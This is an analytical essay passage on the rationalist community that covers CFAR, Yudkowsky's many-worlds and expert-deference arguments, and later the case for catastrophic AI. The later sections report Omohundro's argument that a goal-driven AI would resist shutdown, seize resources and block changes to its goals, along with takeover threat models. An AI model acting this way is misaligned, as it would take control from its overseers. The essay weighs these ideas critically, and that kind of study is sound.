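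Some members checked their own predictions. Alexander published a set every year and scored it afterwards, and a comment on Econlib (2017) reproduces one set of 95. Based on his stated probabilities, about 70 should have come true, and 74 did, a difference well within chance. Of the 29 predictions he made with at least 90% confidence, only one failed. He chose the questions himself, so this tests his calibration more than his foresight, but it is a good result that anybody could check. The same method works much less well for forecasts about advanced AI, because the outcomes may not be known for decades.

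### CFAR since 2015

CFAR next tried to measure its effect on what its alumni did with their lives. In May 2016 the staff surveyed them and counted those who were now on a path that could do a great deal of good, if that path was substantially better than their old one and CFAR had played a significant part in the change. The staff judged that 18% of respondents met all three conditions.

The post *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* criticised this measure because it relied on people's memories of why they had changed, and because nobody else used it, so the results couldn't be compared with those of other programmes. It suggested personality tests and Raven's Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. A commenter replied that training hardly ever improves the kind of intelligence this test measures, so a useful workshop might well leave the scores unchanged.

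Keys answered that CFAR was still collecting the standard psychological measures, but mainly to check that the workshops had some effect. The measures were little help in improving the classes because results arrived months later, a single workshop had too few participants to give a clear signal, and staff couldn't tell which class had caused a change in conscientiousness. These difficulties were real, but they left staff relying heavily on their own and participants' impressions when revising the course.

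CFAR had meanwhile decided to focus on helping people who might work on AI safety. It ran few workshops after early 2020. In 2022 Salamon published her thoughts on why it had not got further towards an art of rationality that worked. In 2025 she announced CFAR's return, with pilot workshops planned for that November and for January 2026.

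## Trusting one's own judgement over expert opinion

Training in reasoning would be most valuable where specialists have the facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Yudkowsky thought this happened fairly often, and that a careful amateur could then settle a question years before the specialists did. His view of AI depended on this claim, since few AI researchers shared that view in 2008, but he took his main demonstration from physics.

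### The argument for many-worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction, which can combine several possibilities at once. Suppose a detector is about to measure whether an electron's spin points up or down. Beforehand, the electron can be in the state

$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle+\beta\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

where α and β are the weights of the two possibilities. Schrödinger's equation, the basic law for how quantum states change, also applies to the detector. After the two interact, it gives

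$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{reads up}\rangle+\beta\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{reads down}\rangle$$

Nobody has ever seen a detector show both readings. Many textbooks deal with this by adding a second law, under which a measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" so that one of the two terms disappears. The chance that "up" survives is |α|², a formula known as the Born rule. This account is the usual version of the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the second law. Both terms then remain, each with its own copy of the detector and of the physicist reading it. Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two branches from noticeably affecting each other, a process called decoherence.

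Yudkowsky explained all this in a long series of essays in 2008 and drew the moral in *The Dilemma*. The two theories predict the same results for every experiment anyone has done, so the evidence doesn't favor either. But many-worlds has one law fewer. Yudkowsky called this "strict simplicity" and wrote that one could write both theories as computer programs and count the lines. Solomonoff's prior then does the rest, because it halves a theory's probability for each extra binary digit. With M for many-worlds, C for collapse and L for the length of each program,

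$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid C)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(C)}=1\times 2^{\,L_C-L_M}$$

If the collapse law took 30 extra digits, for example, the odds in favor of many-worlds would be about a billion to one. Yudkowsky added that collapse would be a strange law, the only one in physics that acts faster than light and has no exact definition. He thought physicists accepted it because someone had happened to propose it first.

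Yudkowsky thought that physicists who ignored many-worlds were behaving as good scientists should. The rules of science, as he described them, require a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test, and many-worlds makes no new prediction that anyone can currently check. He concluded that readers had to choose between science and probability theory.

The choice was for individual readers deciding what to believe, and he didn't want laboratories to give up experiments. He wrote that the demand for new predictions stops people from adding angels to every theory because they find angels elegant, and that a few lessons on Solomonoff induction would not replace that protection. He mentioned Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a theorem about Bayesian reasoners and also helped test the Torah for hidden prophecies.

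The essay opens with a comment from a reader who now found many-worlds obvious, but distrusted this belief because it was the first explanation he had understood. Yudkowsky was delighted with the comment. The reader had good reason to be suspicious, since he had learned the subject from someone arguing for one side.

### Simplicity and the missing probabilities

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) criticised three of the essays. He agreed that the order in which scientists think of theories can matter in the short run, but said it should not matter in the long run. He objected that both interpretations fit the data equally well, so Bayes' theorem cannot move anyone from one to the other. He also thought simplicity and beauty had often led scientists to the wrong theory.

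The first of these objections leaves out the prior odds. When two theories make the same predictions, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds stay as they were, and Yudkowsky's whole case depends on those odds. One commenter told Pigliucci that he could invent five rivals to any scientific theory, all making identical predictions, and that they would not all be equally probable.

Other commenters thought that scientists already knew this. If someone says that humans evolved from apes and that God then gave them an undetectable soul, a biologist can prefer the version without the soul, even if it was proposed later and no experiment could distinguish the two. The "Science" that Yudkowsky asked readers to abandon is therefore stricter than what scientists practise, and much of his dilemma disappears.

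The Born rule causes more trouble for his argument. Suppose |α|² is 0.9. Experiments then give "up" nine times out of ten, but Schrödinger's equation produces one branch with "up" and one with "down", and counting branches would suggest 50% each. A commenter who knew the physics said that many-worlds would be very hard to refuse if its supporters could derive the correct probabilities from the remaining laws, but he had never seen a clear derivation. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch and others have offered derivations based on how a rational person would bet, but critics dispute their assumptions. Yudkowsky called the problem a serious mystery in another essay in the series. If physicists have to add the Born rule separately, many-worlds loses part of its advantage in simplicity.

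The line count also depends on what the program has to do. Solomonoff's method favors short programs that reproduce an observer's data. A program that calculates the whole wavefunction produces every branch at once, so it needs further instructions to pick out the branch in which this observer saw "up". Those instructions might be as long as the collapse law. Nobody has written either program in full, so counting lines is a much less definite test than it sounds. On LessWrong, one reader asked which programming language Yudkowsky meant. Another reader, Tanksley, thought the bigger problem was that nobody can prove a given program is the shortest for its task.

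Some readers felt that one world must be simpler than many. This is a weaker objection, because Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of the program needed to describe a theory, not on the number of objects the theory implies. Astronomers likewise don't consider a theory less plausible because it implies more galaxies.

### What physicists think

Physicists have been answering polls on how to interpret quantum mechanics for decades, and the Copenhagen interpretation usually comes first without a majority. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) revisits a 1997 workshop where it came first with 27%. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reported a poll from a small conference, where 21% of respondents said they had switched interpretations several times. The two largest surveys date from 2025. For one, Nature e-mailed more than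 15,000 researchers, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints its report. The other was an open online questionnaire in Physics Magazine, which Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Big Mysteries Survey*.

| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 18% |
| Physicists, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% |
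| Nature, 2025 | over 1,100 | 36% | 15% |
| Physics Magazine, 2025 | 1,675 | 35.7% | 11% |

*The respondents chose to answer, so the figures are rough. Nature (2025) later noted that it had counted supporters of another interpretation, consistent histories, together with those of many-worlds.*

In the latest survey, "no opinion" and "other" each got more votes than many-worlds. Yudkowsky had told readers at the start of his series that most theoretical physicists probably thought the wavefunction was real. In Nature's survey, which also included experimentalists, 36% thought the wavefunction represents something real, 47% called it a useful tool, and 8% thought it describes subjective beliefs.

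Yudkowsky's argument against collapse also assumes that the wavefunction is a physical object, part of which suddenly vanishes. But only 29% of the Copenhagen supporters in Nature's survey thought the wavefunction was real, while 63% saw it as information about what a measurement will find. For them, collapse means updating that information after a measurement, much as one updates a weather forecast after looking out of the window. So the argument applies to about a tenth of all respondents, plus the 4% who preferred theories in which the wavefunction collapses by itself. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that those who see the wavefunction as information don't explain what the information is about, but that is a different argument, and it is harder to support by comparing how much code each theory would need.

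The survey also supports Yudkowsky's claim that many physicists hadn't thought hard about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Several specialists told Nature that physicists accept Copenhagen out of habit, and only 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations of the theory or its philosophy chose it. Just 24% of all respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct. However, the people who have thought hard about the question know the simplicity argument and still disagree.

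Some experts are as confident in many-worlds as he was. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Deutsch and other supporters compare the theory to Copernican astronomy and treat doubts about it as a subject for sociologists. Aaronson rejects the comparison, as his title indicates. A reader can reasonably prefer many-worlds, but it was a poor example of a question whose right answer was supposed to be beyond dispute. The median LessWrong member, who gave it a 50% probability in 2014, seems not to have found it so clear.

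### Philosophers and zombies

LessWrong's writers were even more dismissive of philosophers. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who soon became head of the Singularity Institute, called philosophy a "diseased discipline" in an essay. He complained that most philosophers relied too much on intuition and knew too little science, though he made an exception for a minority who worked closely with scientists. Earlier that month he had told members that many of their standard positions had been common among followers of the American philosopher W. V. Quine for half a century, which would mean that LessWrong's members had partly rediscovered what one group of experts already believed.

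Yudkowsky's favorite example was the dispute over zombies. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that one can coherently imagine a creature physically identical to a human that has no conscious experience. If such zombies are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, so consciousness must be something beyond them. Yudkowsky answered that a zombie Chalmers would write the same books about consciousness as the real one. The real Chalmers's consciousness would then play no part in causing him to write them, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were true.

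Chalmers pointed out in the comments that this is an argument against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. He believed zombies were possible but did not endorse epiphenomenalism, and said the first view does not imply the second. Yudkowsky's objection was a good one, but Chalmers had dealt with it twelve years earlier, in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996) on why people talk about consciousness if physics alone explains what they say.

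Yudkowsky's conclusion was not unusual either. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, only 23% of professional philosophers thought zombies were possible. He was mainly complaining that philosophers still considered the question open, because he thought they were far too slow to settle it.

In 2015 Topher Hallquist, an atheist blogger who had written for LessWrong, made this complaint about Yudkowsky in a long article accusing the community of being "against scientific rationality". He argued that philosophy is slow because its questions are hard, and that anyone who claims to have settled them alone deserves scepticism. Scott Alexander defended Yudkowsky in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, which quotes the article at length. Alexander recalled that Hallquist himself had boasted of seeing through a famous philosopher's proof of God at about the age of 12, and had given up on a book defending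 Thomas Aquinas after 20 pages. He wrote that philosophy seems obvious to each person who does it, and that everyone ends up sure that some brilliant people are wrong.

That is a fair criticism of Hallquist, but it does little to defend Yudkowsky. If nearly everyone in philosophy feels sure and most of them must be wrong, feeling sure is very weak evidence of being right, whoever feels it. One commenter on Alexander's post asked what philosophy was supposed to be slow compared with, since LessWrong claimed to have solved only two or three philosophical problems. He added that academic philosophers are expected to answer objections, while objections to LessWrong's solutions often went unanswered.

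### Cryonics

Hallquist also accused Yudkowsky of being sure that cryonics would work, although Hallquist had signed up for it himself. Alexander's best reply was that, in the reader surveys, the average person who had signed up gave cryonics only a 12% chance of working. He said they were gambling because they thought even a small chance of a vastly longer life was worth a modest monthly payment.

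The 12% figure may describe a different group, because Alexander's own analysis of the 2012 survey had found that average among all experienced members, most of whom had not signed up. *LessWrong and cryonics*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, explains how such averages can mislead. In 2013 experienced members gave cryonics a 15% chance on average and newcomers gave it 21%, yet 13% of the experienced members had signed up and none of the newcomers had, which makes it look as though doubters were signing up. But when another member separated the experienced members by whether they had signed up, the average was 26% among those who had and 12% among those who had not. Branwen also pooled the surveys from 2009 to 2014 and found that members who gave cryonics a higher chance tended to be closer to signing up (a correlation of 0.27). Even 26% is far from certainty, so Alexander's main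 point about those who signed up still holds.

His defense of Yudkowsky's own estimate is weaker. Yudkowsky had divided the question into three parts. He gave the basic technology an 80% to 90% chance of working, said he had no special insight into whether cryonics companies would survive, and refused to put a number on whether humanity would last long enough to revive anyone. Alexander filled the gaps with guesses:

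$$0.9\times 0.75\times 0.1\approx 7\%$$

Alexander then compared the result with the 12%. But the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* records that the survey asked for the chance of revival assuming no catastrophe destroys civilization first. Without the factor for catastrophe, Alexander's guesses give Yudkowsky an estimate of about 68%, while the most common survey answer in 2014 was 10%. Hallquist was wrong to call Yudkowsky certain, but Yudkowsky does seem to have been far more confident than most of his readers, and even Alexander thought him overconfident about the technology.

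### Was LessWrong against science?

Hallquist argued more broadly that humans need the rules of science because they reason badly. A perfect reasoner might not need them, but Hallquist thought that giving them up for that reason would be like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Science progresses through institutions in which experts check one another's work, and someone who wants to improve on the experts usually has to become one first.

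Alexander answered that he wanted more tools. As a young psychiatrist, he asked two of the leading psychiatrists in his state how to treat his patients, and they gave opposite answers with complete confidence. His patients couldn't wait 50 years for better studies. He also described a careful meta-analysis that found evidence for psychic powers, with a less than one in eight billion probability of getting such a result by chance alone. He argued that scientists still don't believe in psychic powers because they give the idea a very low prior, so they are already using Bayesian reasoning where the usual rules would mislead them.

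The two examples show that judgement is needed, but neither involves an amateur overruling the experts in a field. Alexander had to choose between experts who disagreed, and almost all scientists share his view of psychic powers.

The charge about nutrition was closer to a real test. Yudkowsky had written that dietary scientists had killed millions of people by ignoring their own evidence, and linked to an article by the journalist Gary Taubes, whom Hallquist considered a crank. Alexander estimated that half of Taubes's claims were wrong, a quarter were right but already well known, and a quarter were right and not well known. But he defended the "millions". He wrote that obesity killed about 370,000 Americans a year, so if official advice to eat less fat had made the problem even 10% worse over 30 years, the total would be over a million. Nutritionists had by then largely dropped their general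 warnings about fat, which supports part of Taubes's criticism. But the estimate of deaths depends entirely on the 10%, which is only a supposition, so Yudkowsky had made a very serious accusation on thin evidence.

Some of Hallquist's charges were unfair. For example, he wrote that Yudkowsky had not told readers to look at other accounts of quantum mechanics, but Alexander found a comment in which Yudkowsky advised them to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trusted. In the same comment, Yudkowsky said he was relying mostly on the fact that neither Aaronson, nor Hanson, nor any of several thousand readers had told him the physics was wrong. That is a reasonable check on his explanation of the theory, though it doesn't show whether many-worlds is true.

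LessWrong members ran experiments on themselves, argued about statistics and read the research literature, so the community was not against science. But Hallquist's argument about Superman still holds, because a method that would work for an ideal reasoner may work badly for people, and the community had little evidence that its members judged scientific disputes better than specialists did.

### Zvan on scholarship

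The atheist blogger Stephanie Zvan had made a related criticism in *Why I Am Not a Rationalist* (2014). She taught logic and critical thinking in workshops, but objected to treating them as the main way to get things right. She argued that scholars make progress by building on one another's work, while rationalists try to improve one mind at a time. "They think but they don't study," she wrote. In her view, especially on social and political questions, they started from school lessons and popular culture and repeated mistakes that specialists had corrected long ago. She thought they were often convinced that they must be right because they knew how to think.

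Alexander's reply, *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, accused her of confusing the community with the philosophers also called rationalists. He had some grounds, since she contrasted rationalism with empiricism and described a way of arguing from intuition that few members would have recognised as their ideal. He quoted Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", which include empiricism, scholarship and humility. He added that Muehlhauser had cited 57 journal articles in a post on productivity, and that 54% of members over 35 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

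A list of virtues is evidence of what people admire, but a commenter suggested reading Zvan as criticising what they did, and the 57 citations are better evidence of that. Some members plainly did study, and Alexander's reviews of the medical literature were as careful as anyone could ask of a blogger. But Zvan was also writing about the corrections people get after they have done the reading. A historian who submits an article gets them from people who have spent decades on the subject, while someone who posts to a forum of mostly young programmers gets them from people who may all share the same gap in knowledge. The zombie essay fits her description fairly well, and so does Muehlhauser's discovery that followers of Quine had reached many of LessWrong's conclusions first.

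Alexander conceded that rationality is partly an individual effort, like a martial art that people learn from others but in which each has to throw their own punches. He argued that readers have to decide for themselves which experts to believe, and said he would trust a rational person who knew one study over an irrational person who knew 50. He is right that collaboration doesn't remove the need for judgement, since creationists and homeopaths also publish studies, but he didn't show that members had better judgement than the scholars they disagreed with. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), he listed disdain for academia among the stock complaints about rationalists, and said that such complaints mix basic mistakes with criticisms rationalists had already made.

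### When to defer

Alexander had earlier made a strong argument for deferring to experts in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013). He described reading the pseudo-historian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him convincing, then being persuaded by a rebuttal, and then being won back by a reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. If a false argument would persuade him as easily as a true one, being persuaded isn't evidence that the argument is true, and he should keep his original opinion, which for most people means accepting what the experts say. He thought ordinary people who ignore clever arguments are often behaving sensibly, though he was glad a few people take strange ideas seriously.

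The same test applies to the reader who found many-worlds obvious. He had no way of knowing whether an equally skilled writer could have made Bohm's theory, another rival to the Copenhagen interpretation, seem just as obvious.

In 2017 the argument became a general debate about epistemic modesty. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, defended a strong form of modesty. He thought people should form their own impressions but base their beliefs on the balance of expert opinion, counting themselves as only one voice among many. Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that people should look at the experts' incentives. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, so obvious mistakes in share prices disappear quickly. But when a central bank makes a mistake, outsiders can't profit by correcting it, and the officials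 responsible may lose nothing.

Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from reading economics blogs that the bank was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. A new governor took over in 2013 and created much more. Yudkowsky reported that real economic growth then reached 2.3%, after a period of falling output, and took this as confirmation.

The growth figures don't clearly support this account. Japan's real output had grown by about 4% in 2010 and by more than 1% in 2012, before the change. Growth was about 2% in 2013 and close to zero in 2014, when a rise in sales tax also hurt spending. The looser policy may well have been right, and many economists favored it. But Yudkowsky had sided with some experts against others, which is much easier than outthinking a whole profession, and one good year could not show that his side was correct.

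The idea about incentives is still useful because it gives people a reason to distrust experts that doesn't depend on how clever they feel. Incentives can explain why an institution might persist in an error, but a person needs separate evidence that it has made one. For example, physicists have little to gain from settling the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but that doesn't make the many-worlds interpretation true.

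Strong modesty also has problems, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and experts on a question are often people who already took it seriously. In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky repeated a joke by Michael Vassar, then a colleague in the movement, that it was lucky most people believe in God, since otherwise it would be hard to reject the case for following the majority. Alexander admitted in the comments on his reply to Hallquist that he knew of no principled way to find a middle ground between trusting every proof that convinces him and adopting the beliefs of the largest group.

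People can also judge a thinker by their record in fields where others can check it. In 2023 a philosophy blogger called Omnizoid argued that Yudkowsky is frequently and confidently wrong, and that people should therefore trust him less on other subjects. Omnizoid's examples were zombies, a theory of rational choice Yudkowsky had helped develop, and his view that most animals are not conscious. On zombies, Omnizoid repeated the point Chalmers had made 15 years earlier.

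In one of the milder rebuttals, a reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought that some of Omnizoid's philosophy was slightly wrong, but none of it badly wrong. The reader called Yudkowsky's view about animals an extreme minority position, though one that at least one serious expert had held, and agreed that he was much too confident on all three subjects, but added that many professional philosophers are overconfident too. Omnizoid chose the three cases because they looked bad, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They are better evidence about his confidence, since he expressed near certainty on questions where well-informed people disagree, as he had with many-worlds. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) had already asked how far people should defer to him on AI, while granting that he had probably thought about AI's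 risks for longer than anyone else.

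## The argument that AI could be catastrophic

For years, anyone who wanted to examine Yudkowsky's argument about AI rather than defer to him had to follow it through hundreds of essays and comment threads. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for an academic collection, and the Institute's supporters recommended it to sceptics as the clearest account of the basics. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it came, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They argued that this second step could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it, but that controlling it would bring enormous benefits.

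### Five premises

The case starts from the premise that people could build AGI this century. This seemed clearly possible in principle, since human brains are physical objects that already have general intelligence. The date was harder to predict. Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that experts have a poor record in long-range forecasting, but noted that many experts expected human-level AI by 2050 or 2100 and hardly any expected it within five years. In a 2011 survey of 35 people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, though people who attend such a conference probably take the idea more seriously than most. There were good data on the growth of computing power, but no one could tell from them how much an AGI would need.

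The second premise is that an AGI might improve itself very quickly. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking wartime codes, proposed this in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Muehlhauser and Salamon added that software has advantages over brains, because people can copy it in seconds, edit it and run it on faster hardware.

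Whether this produces an explosion depends on how the gains add up. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes an AI better by an amount x, and each round makes possible a further gain r times as large as the last. If r is less than 1, the total gain is

$$x+rx+r^2x+\dots=\frac{x}{1-r}$$

Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to another r times as large. If r is 0.5, its total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. If r is 1 or more, the AI keeps improving until it reaches some physical limit. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If that average had been just below 1, the reaction would have died out. Nobody had measured r for an AI, or how long each round of improvement would take. Yudkowsky's best evidence was another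 analogy. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzees' and similar in design, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft, so a modest change in design can apparently produce a huge change in ability.

Bostrom called the third premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have no goal except making paperclips. The thesis rests purely on argument, and it follows fairly easily if intelligence means skill at achieving goals, which is roughly how Muehlhauser and Salamon defined it. But it establishes only that such a machine is possible, not what programmers are likely to build.

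The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the fourth premise in 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then no longer try to win. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, which is why the Institute expected a powerful AI to compete with people for resources even if it wasn't hostile to them. Omohundro based his argument on the economic theory of rational choice and had no experiments with AI systems to cite.

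The last premise is that human values are hard to specify. A machine told to maximise pleasure might put electrodes in everyone's brain, and one told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill us all. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, started from thought experiments like these and surveyed research in psychology and neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. The research is good evidence that human motives are complicated and that people describe them badly, but weaker evidence that a machine couldn't learn them, because the studies were all about people. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested giving an AI the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought longer, but nobody knew how to program this.

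### Hanson and the speed of takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson also expected machines to transform the economy, but he doubted that one project would leave everybody else behind. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for a few million dollars to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it is ready to take over the world. No sensible investor would believe this, and Hanson asked why an AI project should be more believable. He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team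 build better ones. The tools were excellent, but other people copied them and the whole industry benefited.

Hanson also looked at economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. He thought another jump in the growth rate was plausible and that AI might cause it, after which the economy would double in weeks or months. But Britain industrialised first without conquering everyone else, because its rivals bought, copied and stole its inventions. Hanson expected advances in AI to spread in the same way. He thought useful minds consist mostly of a great deal of accumulated knowledge, which many firms would build up and trade, and that a single brilliant insight would not be enough.

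Yudkowsky replied that none of these precedents involved a mind rewriting itself. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would get better at making further improvements, and it wouldn't have to buy anything from its rivals. Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for planning projects, but he argued that it fails for an event with no close precedent. He thought people then have to reason from causes and accept only rough, qualitative predictions.

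This limit on the outside view is reasonable, but it left Yudkowsky with little to check his prediction against. Hanson had figures, but only for three eras, and the figures for the oldest era are very rough.

The Institute's plans depended a good deal on which of them was right. If one AI gets far ahead of everyone, the goals its builders gave it determine the future, and they get only one attempt. If thousands of firms own machines of similar ability, rivals can contain a badly designed one, and people have time to learn from smaller failures. In Hanson's version, people could still gradually lose control to an economy of machines, but there is much less reason to stake everything on perfecting the first design.

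### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI. The Institute had helped fund the start of his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a while gave him the title of director of research. In October 2010, after commenters on his blog told him they hoped his work would fail so that it wouldn't kill everyone, he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the futurist think tank IEET reprinted.

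The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He objected to "very probably", and he complained that a community so proud of its rationality had never written the argument down. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and had to piece it together himself:

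1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself explosively, and people won't be able to stop it.
4. Unless its designers proved it Friendly in advance, the result will probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

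Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if one accepted the premises. He found the first fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He was no surer of this than of its opposite. He rejected the second because human values have changed greatly over the centuries and already take many forms. On the third, he thought an intelligence explosion was possible, but only after an AGI had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. On the fourth, he had no idea of the odds and didn't think anyone else did either.

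He also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. A proof about a computer program relies on assumptions about the physical world, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behavior, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. He pointed out that people would also die because of delay, since a beneficial AGI could cure diseases.

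Goertzel was right that the argument needed to be written out. Muehlhauser agreed in 2012 that the Institute's arguments were often vague, and his chapter with Salamon helped to remedy this. But the chapter's claim that an uncontrolled explosion *could* destroy everything people value is weaker than the one Goertzel attacked, and he accepted it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), from January 2012, begins with a list of things the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. In it, Goertzel called the claim about an uncontrolled explosion almost obvious. A forum member then wondered how he could fail to understand why people found his project alarming.

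Goertzel acknowledged that his plan to experiment on early AGIs was sensible only if they couldn't suddenly become uncontrollable, which was the point in dispute. A few months after the "Scary Idea" post, he and a colleague published *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), which called Good's vision of an intelligence explosion "quite plausible". So most of the disagreement was about how much warning people would get.

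Goertzel had also listed Bostrom among the thinkers who knew the Institute's views and didn't accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom later published *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known defence of much of the argument. Goertzel (2015) reviewed the book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* and criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for picturing every advanced AI as a machine that maximises a reward.

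### Karnofsky's first objection: a design nobody could test

The most influential criticism came from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whose readers kept asking him to evaluate the Institute as a charity. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he had written that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the Institute, partly because of how it was run and partly because of three objections to its argument. Muehlhauser read a draft and told him that most of his complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered.

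Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute has designed one, has a formal argument that its goals are safe, and has had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute then switched the AI on.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted the forum member Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers regularly prove that a scheme is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such failures. Karnofsky listed further ways a Friendly design could fail. The programmers might express their values correctly but find that those values lead to terrible results, or the AI might have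 good goals but a wrong picture of the world. His underlying reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that this plan would be the largest bet in history on an untested theory.

Muehlhauser accepted most of this and added dangers of his own, such as an AI whose goals change meaning when it revises its basic concepts of the world. Yudkowsky objected to the number in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), writing that the complexity of human values and the number of subtle traps are both finite. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something. He also denied that the Institute thought a proof would guarantee safety. The proof was meant to show that the AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself. He thought the AI might work if it had such a proof, but that disaster was certain otherwise.

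Yudkowsky was right that 90% was a guess. But he also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem "and there was no penalty for guessing wrong". Karnofsky's complaint was that there would be a penalty for guessing wrong and no chance to guess again. If the Institute's other premises were true, this objection was less a reason to doubt the danger than to think it was even worse than the Institute said, but it did count against the Institute's proposed solution.

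### Tools and agents

In his second objection, Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data, and explains the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent does the same kind of calculation and then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool by leaving out the action.

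Karnofsky thought almost all existing software worked this way or could easily be made to, including Watson, the IBM program that had beaten champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A tool has no goals, so it has no reason to deceive anybody. If people still wanted a Friendly agent, a very intelligent tool could help them design and test one. Yet the Institute's papers assumed that an AGI would be an agent. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper on the goals of advanced AI defined an AI as a system that acts on goals, so it couldn't show whether an AGI would have goals.

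People had given Karnofsky three replies in conversation. The first was that an AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program had to be an agent. He thought a tool could make a fixed number of improvements and then stop. The second was that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could ask permission. The third was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless would hardly slow down to apply the Institute's theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against such people instead.

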